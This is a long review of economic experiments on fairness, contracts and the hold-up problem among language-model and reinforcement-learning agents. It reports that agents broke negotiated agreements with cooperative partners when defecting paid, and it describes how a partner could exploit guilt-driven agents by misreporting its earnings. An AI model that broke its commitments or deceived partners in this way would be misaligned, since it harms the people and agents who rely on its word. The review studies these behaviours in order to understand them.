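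A selfish seller has only a small reason to invest, even when it knows the buyer is fair. A fair buyer would pay 5 for the unadapted product, leaving each party with 5, so the seller gains only 2 by adapting it. If the buyer pays nothing, the seller loses 8 by adapting. The seller should therefore adapt only if it thinks the buyer is more than 80 per cent likely to be fair, though this threshold is somewhat lower if selfish buyers raise their offers for fear of refusal. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, only 40 per cent of people have a *β* above 0.5. The people who invested without a contract were either optimistic about buyers or had another motive, such as raising the total payoff.

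Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that their finding "might be attributed" to contracts serving as reference points for what each party feels entitled to, an idea from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller who has signed an option at 15 may resent a later offer of 5 more strongly than a seller who never had a contract would. The buyer may anticipate this resentment or feel bound by the agreed price.

Other experiments with people support this account. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, found that an initial contract had a highly significant effect on how buyers and sellers behaved when they renegotiated. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, found that the mechanism still operates when the parties can make informal agreements or revise the contract.

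A party that resents losing an agreed price still cares about a kind of fairness, but judges an offer against the agreement instead of the other party's earnings. The two motives are hard to separate in this game because the agreed price of 15 also makes payoffs equal after an investment. The contract may have helped partly by drawing attention to the equal division, as messages did in Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment.

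### Were the sellers right not to invest?

The agents playing sellers might have been too pessimistic about buyers. No seller adapted the product under the renegotiable option or without a contract, so the games never showed how a buyer would respond to an investment. Yao and colleagues therefore tested buyers' responses separately, telling some that the seller had adapted the product and others that it had not.

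Every buyer offered 0 or 1, even for an adapted product worth 22, and none used the option to buy at 15. Offers were just as low when Yao and colleagues tripled all the amounts, making the product worth 66. A seller that had adapted would have lost almost the full cost of 8. The sellers' forecasts were therefore accurate, and the underlying problem was that buyers would not pay for an investment once the seller had made it.

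Yao and colleagues told each agent to maximise its firm's profit, which could explain this behaviour on its own. They repeated three of the contracts without that instruction. They also stopped asking sellers to state the revenue they expected, since the question might have led sellers to work out the answer. Sellers still adapted in every game with the binding option and in none of the others.

This makes it unlikely that a single instruction was all that kept the agents from acting fairly. But it doesn't show how they would behave in a neutral setting, because the prompts still introduced them as sales and procurement agents for named firms, and one of the two wordings described the payoffs as profits.

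The models may also have simply recalled the textbook lesson that an option protects investment. Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers so that investing under the binding option was no longer profitable. In one case, the buyer could pay 10 for a product worth 14 unadapted and 42 adapted. The buyer would buy either way, so adapting only added to the seller's costs. None of the 48 sellers in such games adapted the product, although the option price was above the cost of adapting.

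In other games, adapting secured the sale but cost more than the option price. Sol never signed such a contract as a seller. Opus faced the choice of whether to adapt nine times and never did. The agents seem to have followed the payoffs they were given, though there is less evidence from this second kind of game.

Another test made the buyer the investor and replaced the seller with an automated pricing program. In all 768 decisions, Opus and Sol invested nothing when the program set the price and chose the most profitable investment when they set it themselves. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse when they could set the price. Luna gave up an average of 88.9 out of an attainable 137.0, mostly by offering the program more than necessary.

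Yao and colleagues then told the smaller models that the program would accept any price of at least 0.5. Haiku stopped overpaying, so it had probably misjudged the program. Luna still overpaid by an average of 33.8. This might reflect a habit of paying a reasonable price or just poor reasoning, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments they compare used different procedures, that their main results come from only two models, and that Opus never played against itself. They also note that each game was a single encounter, and they expect that renegotiable contracts could become useful again when the parties meet repeatedly or have reputations to protect.

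### Fairness in other games

Other experiments have found language models to be very fair, sometimes fairer than people. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on games that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had run with 112 people. One was the trust game, a small hold-up problem. In one version, both players get 30 if the first does not invest. If the first invests, the second can return part of the gain, leaving both with 50, or keep it all, leaving the investor with 10 and itself with 90.

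The table gives averages over six versions of each game. In the ultimatum game, the proposer could offer only an equal split or one particular unequal split.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% |
| Returns part of the gain | 33% | 95% |
| Offers an equal split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% |
| Fitted envy, *α* | 0.16 | 0.04 |
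| Fitted guilt, *β* | 0.24 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o also refused the most unequal split, 85 to 15, in 46 per cent of cases, although refusing left each player with 10. People refused it in 19 per cent of cases. The fitted envy does not predict GPT-4o's refusals, since a responder with an *α* of 0.04 would accept. A later summary by three members of the same team, Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, gives GPT-4o's guilt as 0.67 and its envy as 0.18. The high guilt estimate is therefore more dependable than the envy estimate.

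Lu and colleagues stress that GPT-4o hardly responded to changes in the payoffs, whereas the share of people who invested ranged from 18 to 62 per cent. They suggest that the model may follow a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. But a second player with a *β* above 0.5 would return the money in all six versions, so these trust games cannot distinguish a fixed rule from strong guilt.

Two other models in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, were trained to reason before they answer. They almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game.

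*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports a similar spread across six models in an ultimatum game where proposers could offer any amount. Human proposers offer slightly more than 40 per cent of the total on average.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
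| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Offers above half do not fit inequity aversion, since they leave the proposer with less than the other player. The models' explanations mostly present generous offers as a way to avoid refusal. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations do not reliably reveal how a model reached its decision, but the explanations are consistent with every model offering more than the minimum it would have accepted.

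Older models also punished unfairness at their own expense. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an observer with 10 points watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could pay between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models all punished more often than people did, and the cost affected their decisions less. People punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment rose sharply as soon as the division moved from 15 and 15 to 16 and 14.

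A dislike of unequal payoffs cannot explain this punishment. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula for groups, an observer would give up 5 points to punish a split of 16 to 14 only if its *α* were above 10. The models seem to have enforced a rule that shares must be equal. The procedure may have contributed, because participants had to rate their emotions before deciding. Liu and colleagues found that rating emotions first increased punishment among people, and increased it more in every model except o3-mini.

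### Why fairness appears in some games and not in this one

The simplest explanation is that newer models, which reason through a problem before acting, are better at working out which choices earn more. The results for o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini suggest this. Yao and colleagues also cite a contracting experiment in which people often relied on bonuses that required trust, while language models chose enforceable incentives. Reasoning models did so even more.

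However, o3-mini behaved almost selfishly in the games of Lu and colleagues but still paid to punish unfair strangers more often than people did. Reasoning models can therefore still show fairness preferences in some tasks. A model may draw on moral language when it judges someone else's division of money but not when it sets a firm's price.

An agent's generosity also seems to depend on whom it represents. Llama 3.3 offered about 92 per cent when it divided 10 dollars with another AI on its own behalf, but recommended offering about 20 per cent when it advised a person on the same decision. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama were also less generous when advising someone, though Gemma and Mistral hardly changed. Opus and Sol always acted for a firm, even in the version without the profit instruction.

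Some behaviour that looks fair may also be caution about being refused. Such caution would do little to help a seller in the hold-up game, because a buyer confident that the seller will accept any positive price has no strategic reason to offer more. Caution cannot explain GPT-4o's behaviour in the trust game, though, because the second player moves last and nobody can refuse its decision.

These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments used different models as well as different games. A useful test would be to give Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the neutral instructions of the trust game, or to have GPT-4o set the price in the hold-up game. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that GPT-4o, with a guilt weight of 0.61, would pay 15 for the adapted product.

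### Training agents towards a utility function

Lu and colleagues described GPT-4o in the prompt either as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest against a moral rule. The description had little effect, and GPT-4o cooperated at high rates in both cases. They then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on examples of the behaviour they wanted.

Their moral agent follows a principle associated with Immanuel Kant, that one should act as one would want everyone to act. Its utility is

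$$(1-\kappa)\times\text{own expected payoff} + \kappa\times\text{own payoff if the partner used the same strategy},$$

where *κ* is the weight on the moral principle. Lu and colleagues set *κ* to 0.5 for the moral agent and 0 for a selfish one. They used these functions to work out the best choices in prisoner's dilemmas, assuming that partners cooperate as often as people do. The training examples combined each problem with the step-by-step reasoning and the resulting choice.

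Chen and colleagues report that training on a few hundred such examples moved the agents' estimated preferences towards the intended function. The agents' choices also matched their stated beliefs better than GPT-4o's had. Training therefore shaped these preferences more effectively than a description in the prompt did.

This moral preference could greatly increase investment under equal sharing. In the two-party project, a party that invests *a* would earn 10*a* if its partner did the same. When both parties choose at the same time, each extra unit a party invests adds 10*κ* to the moral part of its utility and subtracts 1 − *κ* from the selfish part. A party with *κ* above 1/11 therefore invests 10 whatever it expects its partner to do, whereas an inequity-averse party invests only if it expects its partner to invest too.

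It would not solve the hold-up problem, however. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be the buyer or the seller, as in the games of Lu and colleagues. If everyone paid a high price, an agent would gain as a seller exactly what it lost as a buyer. The moral part of the utility therefore does not depend on the price, while the selfish part is higher for a buyer that pays less. A seller that expects to receive nothing would adapt only if its *κ* were above 2/3.

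The Fehr-Schmidt model of inequity aversion predicts that a buyer with a *β* above 0.5 would pay for the investment, and that a seller that knew this would adapt the product even without a contract. None of these studies tested language-model agents in an investment game with a Fehr-Schmidt objective or an instruction to equalise payoffs.

### When agents write their own contracts

Yao and colleagues' agents could only accept or decline a contract, but in two other experiments from 2026, agents negotiated the terms themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a board game in which two players must give up a chip of the right colour to enter each square. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it earns nothing.

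On some boards, one player can reach the goal alone, while the other needs its help. Suppose the independent player would finish with 70 points and the other needs a single chip. Giving away that chip would lower the independent player's score by 5 points and let the other finish with 75. As in the two-party project, one party's small loss gives the other a much larger gain, but a selfish player won't accept the loss without something in return.

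In one version of the game, players promise to spend chips on each other's later moves, but can break the promise. This creates a hold-up problem, because the player that helps first may get nothing back. Wyse and colleagues let players negotiate contracts before the game begins. One type transfers chips automatically when a player reaches an agreed square. Another transfers points at the end, so a player that needs help can compensate its helper from its winnings. A third keeps the agreement in ordinary language, and a separate language model decides which moves the agreement covers.

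They report that agents did poorly on the unequal boards, and that self-negotiated contracts can produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. The contract result fits the success of the binding option, since agents that do not reward a partner's help out of fairness can still benefit from an agreement that someone else enforces. Each of the six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, was paired with a copy of itself, so the results may not carry over to newer models or mixed pairs.

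Contracts without automatic enforcement were much less reliable. Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks. Prices varied at random, and some food spoiled or got lost in delivery. The customer paid and the supplier produced in alternating weeks, so each could break the agreement after the other had kept its side.

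When conditions were fairly predictable, the agents agreed on contracts that benefited both parties. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairs of models did so. Agents also rarely added clauses for unexpected events unless a prompt suggested it. Such incomplete contracts depend more on the parties' goodwill.

The agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in between 16 and 90 per cent of episodes, often because it was profitable. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not solve the problem. Direct instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives against it, reduced the range to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents earned significantly less. Removing a profit instruction had changed nothing for Opus and Sol, so explicitly asking agents to cooperate may be more effective than merely not asking them to maximise profit. But such a request concerns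 keeping a promise, and an agent could follow it while still negotiating a very unequal contract.

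## Does cooperative investment survive selfish or exploitative partners?

In the catering negotiations, language-model agents often broke agreements with partners that had kept them. Partners can do the same to an agent that invests out of fairness if they are selfish, have learned to exploit it, or lie about what they earn. Selfish agents may also eventually replace fair ones if people or developers copy whatever earns the most.

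### Selfish partners in the group

Suppose the two-party project with equal sharing runs for many rounds, and A invests 1 every time. If B keeps investing 10, A earns 109 per round and B earns 1. B can withdraw by also investing 1, which gives each 10. Suppose B can also fine A at the rate used in Harvest, giving up 1 point to remove 50 of A's. The table shows B's utility from one round, using the average human values of *α* and *β* from the meta-analysis.

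| B's preferences | Keeps investing 10 | Invests 10 and fines A | Withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Guilt only (*β* = 0.33) | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Envy only (*α* = 0.47) | −49.8 | −27.7 | 10 |

Guilt makes no difference because B is never ahead. A guilty B has as much reason to withdraw as a selfish one, and no reason to fine. Envy makes free-riding far more unpleasant for B, but this protects B only if it can withdraw or fine A. When B can withdraw, envy raises the benefit of doing so from 9 points to about 60. When B can fine A, envy makes it willing to, and A then earns 59 points instead of the 100 it would get by investing fully. A selfish A earns more by investing if it expects to be fined more than 18 per cent of the time.

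The mixed groups that Hughes and colleagues trained fit this pattern. One envious agent in a group of five could police Harvest, but guilty agents solved Cleanup only when nearly the whole group shared their preference. Hughes and colleagues cite this as evidence that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable".

In the two-party example, a guilty agent would withdraw rather than keep working for a selfish partner. In a larger group, it may keep working because it can be ahead of some partners and behind others. Suppose a guilty agent has 5 apples, two selfish partners have 10 each, and two other agents have none. The guilty agent can reduce its penalty for being ahead of the poorer pair by cleaning the river, even if the selfish pair takes most of the new apples. Without envy, it gives no weight to being behind the selfish pair.

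The evidence that this happens is indirect. Cooperation might fail in mixed groups because guilty agents clean while others profit, or because guilty agents also stop cleaning. A NeurIPS reviewer of the article suggested that guilt was a bad idea for a designer who controls only some of the agents. The reviewer also asked what each type earned in mixed populations. Those figures would help to show which explanation is right, but the article reports outcomes only for the group as a whole.

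The envious agent may not succeed in other games either. Hughes and colleagues argue that policing can emerge when agents first learn to defect, as in Harvest, but not when they first learn to cooperate, as in Cleanup. They say researchers must choose the mix of agent types for each game, and warn that this choice matters most when the game itself produces unequal outcomes.

### Partners trained to exploit

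A selfish partner in these groups learns alongside everyone else. A harder test is to fix one agent's behaviour and train a second to earn as much as it can against the first. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) reports this test in a coin-collecting game, where the learner came to exploit a partner that always cooperated.

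Language models can be exploited in the same way. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several models in three games: a disguised version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing goods. The models started out fairly cooperative, but when each trained only on its own reward, they became greedy in all three games. Agents trained this way could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, when it ran with little reasoning, even though nobody had instructed them to take advantage of a partner.

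The fixed partners in both experiments were cooperative but not designed to be inequity-averse. An inequity-averse agent would stop matching a partner that invested nothing, so it should be harder to exploit in the two-party project. A trained exploiter might still learn how much it could take before the agent stopped matching it, and neither experiment tests this.

Extortion is one way of doing so. An extortioner makes sure that its partner gains by cooperating, but that it gains more itself. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes how learners became vulnerable to this:

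1. An agent trained against a varied pool of simple strategies. It learned to recognise its current opponent's strategy during a game and play the best reply.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They then trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

The frozen agent was vulnerable because it adapted. An agent that always plays the best reply accepts bad terms if cooperating on them earns more than refusing.

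Envy can limit how bad those terms get. Suppose an extortioner gains *χ* points for every point its partner gains, and the two start level. Each point is then worth

$$1 - \alpha(\chi - 1)$$

to an envious partner, which therefore refuses to cooperate if *χ* is above 1 + 1/*α*. For someone with the average *α* of 0.47, the limit is about 3.1. A selfish partner has no limit. Refusing also hurts the extortioner more, since it loses *χ* points for every point its partner gives up.

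Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners earned more than each of their human opponents, but less than the generous co-players did. Participants resisted the extortioners by refusing to cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioners' even more. Either envy or a wish to punish unfair treatment would produce this behaviour.

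### People and prompted agents as exploiters

People who treat one another fairly may not treat machines the same way. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) studied a trust game in which the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100, leaving the first player with nothing. An inequity-averse second player with a *β* above 0.3 chooses the equal outcome.

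The experiment compared 600 people in Japan, who played either this game or a prisoner's dilemma, with 604 people from an earlier study in the United States. The expected payoffs in the table follow from the second players' choices.

| Second players | Partner | Chose the equal outcome | First player's expected payoff from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human | 75% | 52.5 |
| United States | AI | 34% | 23.8 |
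| Japan | Human | 66% | 46.2 |
| Japan | AI | 56% | 39.2 |

Trusting is worthwhile only if at least 43 per cent of second players reciprocate. An AI agent that trusted the American participants would therefore earn less than the 30 points it could have kept by not trusting them, but one that trusted the Japanese participants would earn more.

Distrust cannot explain the American result, because second players chose knowing that their partner had already cooperated. Participants who had exploited an AI partner in either game rated their guilt 0.7 out of 6 on average in the United States and 2.5 in Japan. Guilt therefore depends on the partner as well as the person, so a *β* estimated from games between people may greatly overstate how fairly those people will treat an AI agent.

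The difference between human and AI partners in Japan was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. The AI was also a simple stand-in that cooperated as often as human players had, although the instructions described it as being developed to care about outcomes much as people do.

*The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which also found that people behave more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial. It also describes an experiment in which groups of six had to cooperate to avoid a shared loss. Replacing half of each group with AI agents that had previously avoided the loss did not make the groups more successful, but the human members earned more on average, possibly because they left more of the contributing to the AI agents. A student's literature review, *Behavioral economics for AI-augmented scenarios*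 (Tuloisela, 2024), concludes that people's social preferences tend to persist when they know that another person will receive the AI's earnings.

An agent can also face a partner whose instructions make it unfair. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language-model agents debate how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent consulted documents on an ethical theory. Its partner had either no ethical guidance or instructions to put demographic groups ahead of clinical need.

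When the ethical agent followed John Rawls's principle of helping whoever is worst off, its final proposal met an average of 67 per cent of the worst-served patient's needs after a debate with the neutral partner and 59 per cent after a debate with the biased one. The biased partner's own proposal met 6 per cent. The ethical agent's score on this measure was also lower with the biased partner under the four other theories in the main results. Chaki and colleagues interpret the debates as partly moderating the biased agent, but their main results compare only final proposals, so they show the ethical agent's concessions more clearly than its influence on its partner. The agents were also dividing resources among patients, and neither had anything of its own to lose.

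### Partners that misreport their earnings

Mohamed and colleagues point out that inequity aversion depends on every other agent's reward, so a partner that reports its own reward can benefit from lying about it.

Suppose B invests 1 in the two-party project and reports earning 108 points less than it really does. If A also invests 1, A appears to be 108 points ahead. An A with a *β* above 1/12, the usual threshold under equal sharing, therefore keeps investing until its investment reaches 10. A and B then each appear to earn 1 point, but B actually has 109. If B had reported honestly, guilt would never have led A to invest more than B.

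A could catch this lie because it knows both investments and how the parties share the returns. But if costs were private, B could claim that its investment had cost more, and A could not catch that lie. Reporting low earnings also protects B from an envious partner, which has no reason to fine an agent that seems poor.

In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, agents received everyone's true running sums, so no partner could lie. Later experiments with inequity-averse learners either did the same or had agents estimate rewards from what they observed. These experiments therefore do not test whether a partner would learn to exploit the weakness, which follows from the formula. Agents that estimate rewards from observed events do not need reports, but a partner could still hide its actions from them. In the version by Demir and colleagues, agents also rely on one another's estimates for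 partners they cannot see, so one false estimate could spread.

Piche and colleagues use one game that comes closer to testing honesty. Each player privately learns how much it values some coins, sends one message, and then proposes a division. A player could exaggerate this value, but the game reveals the true values before the next round, when its partner can respond. The agents have no fairness term, so the game tests reciprocity after a possible lie rather than whether a player can manipulate its partner's guilt.

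### Does selection favour selfish agents?

Even if fair agents cooperate well with one another, they may disappear if selfish agents earn more. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which agents act on their preferences, including any dislike of inequality, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* applies this approach to a bargaining game. Two players each demand a quarter, half or three-quarters of a resource, and both get nothing if their demands total more than the whole. Each pair plays 50 rounds, and the players learn from experience, using a partner's past demands to predict its future ones. The fair players put a weight of 0.25 on any gap in payoffs, whichever player is ahead. The table gives the row player's average material payoff. Splitting equally in every round would earn it 250.

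| | Against a selfish partner | Against a fair partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish player** | 228 | 223 |
| **Fair player** | 236 | 234 |

The fair player earns more against either partner, so fairness eventually takes over, however rare it is at the start. Fair pairs waste less because they settle on a stable division after about three rounds, compared with six for selfish pairs. In mixed pairs, fair players are also less willing to accept a quarter. They end up with three-quarters in 7.2 per cent of runs, and their selfish partners in 2.1 per cent.

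This is encouraging for fairness in bargaining, but nobody in that game has to invest before the partner moves. In the two-party project, where the first mover does, fairness survives only if first movers can recognise fair partners. A fair second mover that matches an investment of 10 earns 100, while a selfish one earns 109. If first movers cannot tell the two apart, selfish second movers spread until investing first is no longer worthwhile. If first movers can tell, they invest 10 with fair partners and 1 with selfish ones, so selfish partners earn only 10.

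Earlier models give some support for the idea that recognizing a partner's type helps fairness preferences survive. Torsell reports that Kim and Lee (2023) found that inequity aversion evolved in another bargaining game when players knew their partner's type, but that this result did not hold under uncertainty. Recognition isn't always necessary, though, because Huck and Oechssler (1996) studied a simplified ultimatum game in which a willingness to punish low offers could persist even when players knew only how common each type was.

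Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, asked whether AI agents could make a human population fairer. They simulated 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers playing the ultimatum game. Proposers offer 50 or 10 per cent, and receivers either accept both offers or insist on 50. The simulated people tend to copy others who earn more. The strength of selection determines how closely they follow differences in payoff. The AI agents keep a fixed rule:

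- **Fair proposers** always offer 50 per cent. Under strong selection they had no effect on either group, because lenient receivers earn at least as much as strict ones.
- **Strict receivers** refuse 10 per cent. One was enough under weak selection, while about 58 were needed under strong selection.
- **Discriminating proposers** offer 50 per cent only to receivers who would refuse less. About eight were enough under strong selection, because their offers reward people for being strict.

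The contrast between generosity and strictness resembles the one between guilt and envy in Harvest. The exact numbers are less reliable. With 58 strict agents and 100 lenient people, a low offer earns a proposer 0.57 on average, compared with 0.50 for a fair offer. Fair offers earn more only with more than 80 strict agents, unless some people become strict too. The discriminating proposers also know in advance what every receiver will accept.

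Song and colleagues exempt the AI agents from selection, so the model cannot show whether fair AI agents would survive it. A strict receiver earns nothing when it refuses an offer, but it stays in the population. In practice, someone would have to keep paying for agents that earn less than selfish ones.

### How well do the defences work?

Conditional cooperation is the best-supported defence against exploitation in repeated games. Suppose B invests 10 in the first round and then copies A's previous investment. If A always invests 1, B earns 91 points over ten rounds, only 9 fewer than if it had invested 1 from the start. If B had kept investing 10, it would have earned 10 points. If A cuts its investment to 1 for a single round, it gains 9 points immediately and loses 99 in the next round. Even a selfish A therefore does better to keep investing whenever the chance of another round is above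 1/11.

Lerer and Peysakhovich built a version of this strategy for games with many steps. Learners that had exploited an unconditional cooperator learned to cooperate with this one, and both players earned more in the long run. Always acting selfishly worked less well because, although it protected the fixed agent, it led its partner to become selfish too.

Piche and colleagues trained language models to reciprocate with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better than expected it turned out. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

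$$A_t + w\,B_t\,H_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the agent's own advantage, $B_t$ is its partner's, $H_t$ sums the agent's own recent advantages, and *w* is a positive weight. If the agent has been doing well, training favours actions that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, training favours actions that hurt its partner. A selfish learner trained against the resulting agent failed to exploit it and became cooperative instead.

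Training requires the partner's true advantages, but the trained agent acts only on what it observes. The agent no longer calculates rewards, so a partner cannot distort them by misreporting its earnings.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) considers more sophisticated opponents, which model how others learn and use this to manipulate simpler learners. It reports that agents designed to steer their partners towards mutual benefit resisted such manipulation and induced cooperation in several sequential social dilemmas, without needing to know their partners' learning algorithms.

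Existing language models may also reciprocate without special training. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the researchers made one agent's opponent raise its quantity to 5.625, which counts as defection in that game. The agent responded with 5, then returned to 3.75 once the opponent had cut its quantity to 2.5. The researchers interpret this response as punishment driven by inequity aversion. But under the payoffs they give, two selfish players would also each choose 5 in equilibrium, so the agent may simply have stopped cooperating. Cooperation also faded as the end of the game approached, as one would expect if the agent cooperated for the sake of future rewards.

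The main limitation of conditional cooperation is that it offers little protection in a single encounter or in the final round, where a partner with real guilt would be most valuable.

Punishment can work with only a few enforcers, as in Harvest, but they must be able to impose losses without losing much themselves, and they must know accurately who deserves punishment. The fines can also use up much of what the group gains.

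Partner choice lets investors avoid free-riders without fining them. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) placed selfish learners and learners with various moral rewards in an iterated prisoner's dilemma where agents could choose their partners. Some, but not all, of the moral types steered selfish agents towards cooperation.

Choosing partners helps only if agents can identify the fair ones, and it can backfire when exploiters also choose. *The art of compensation* cites an experiment on honesty in which people cheated machines more than other people, and preferred to play with machines for that reason. An agent with a reputation for fairness may therefore attract partners who want to exploit it.

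A binding contract, such as the option that led language-model sellers to invest, does not depend on the parties being fair or meeting again, but it protects them only through terms that an outsider can enforce. To enforce the option, the court only had to verify whether the buyer had bought at the agreed price. To enforce a contract that promised to equalise earnings, the court would need to know what each party had earned, so both would have a reason to hide their earnings.
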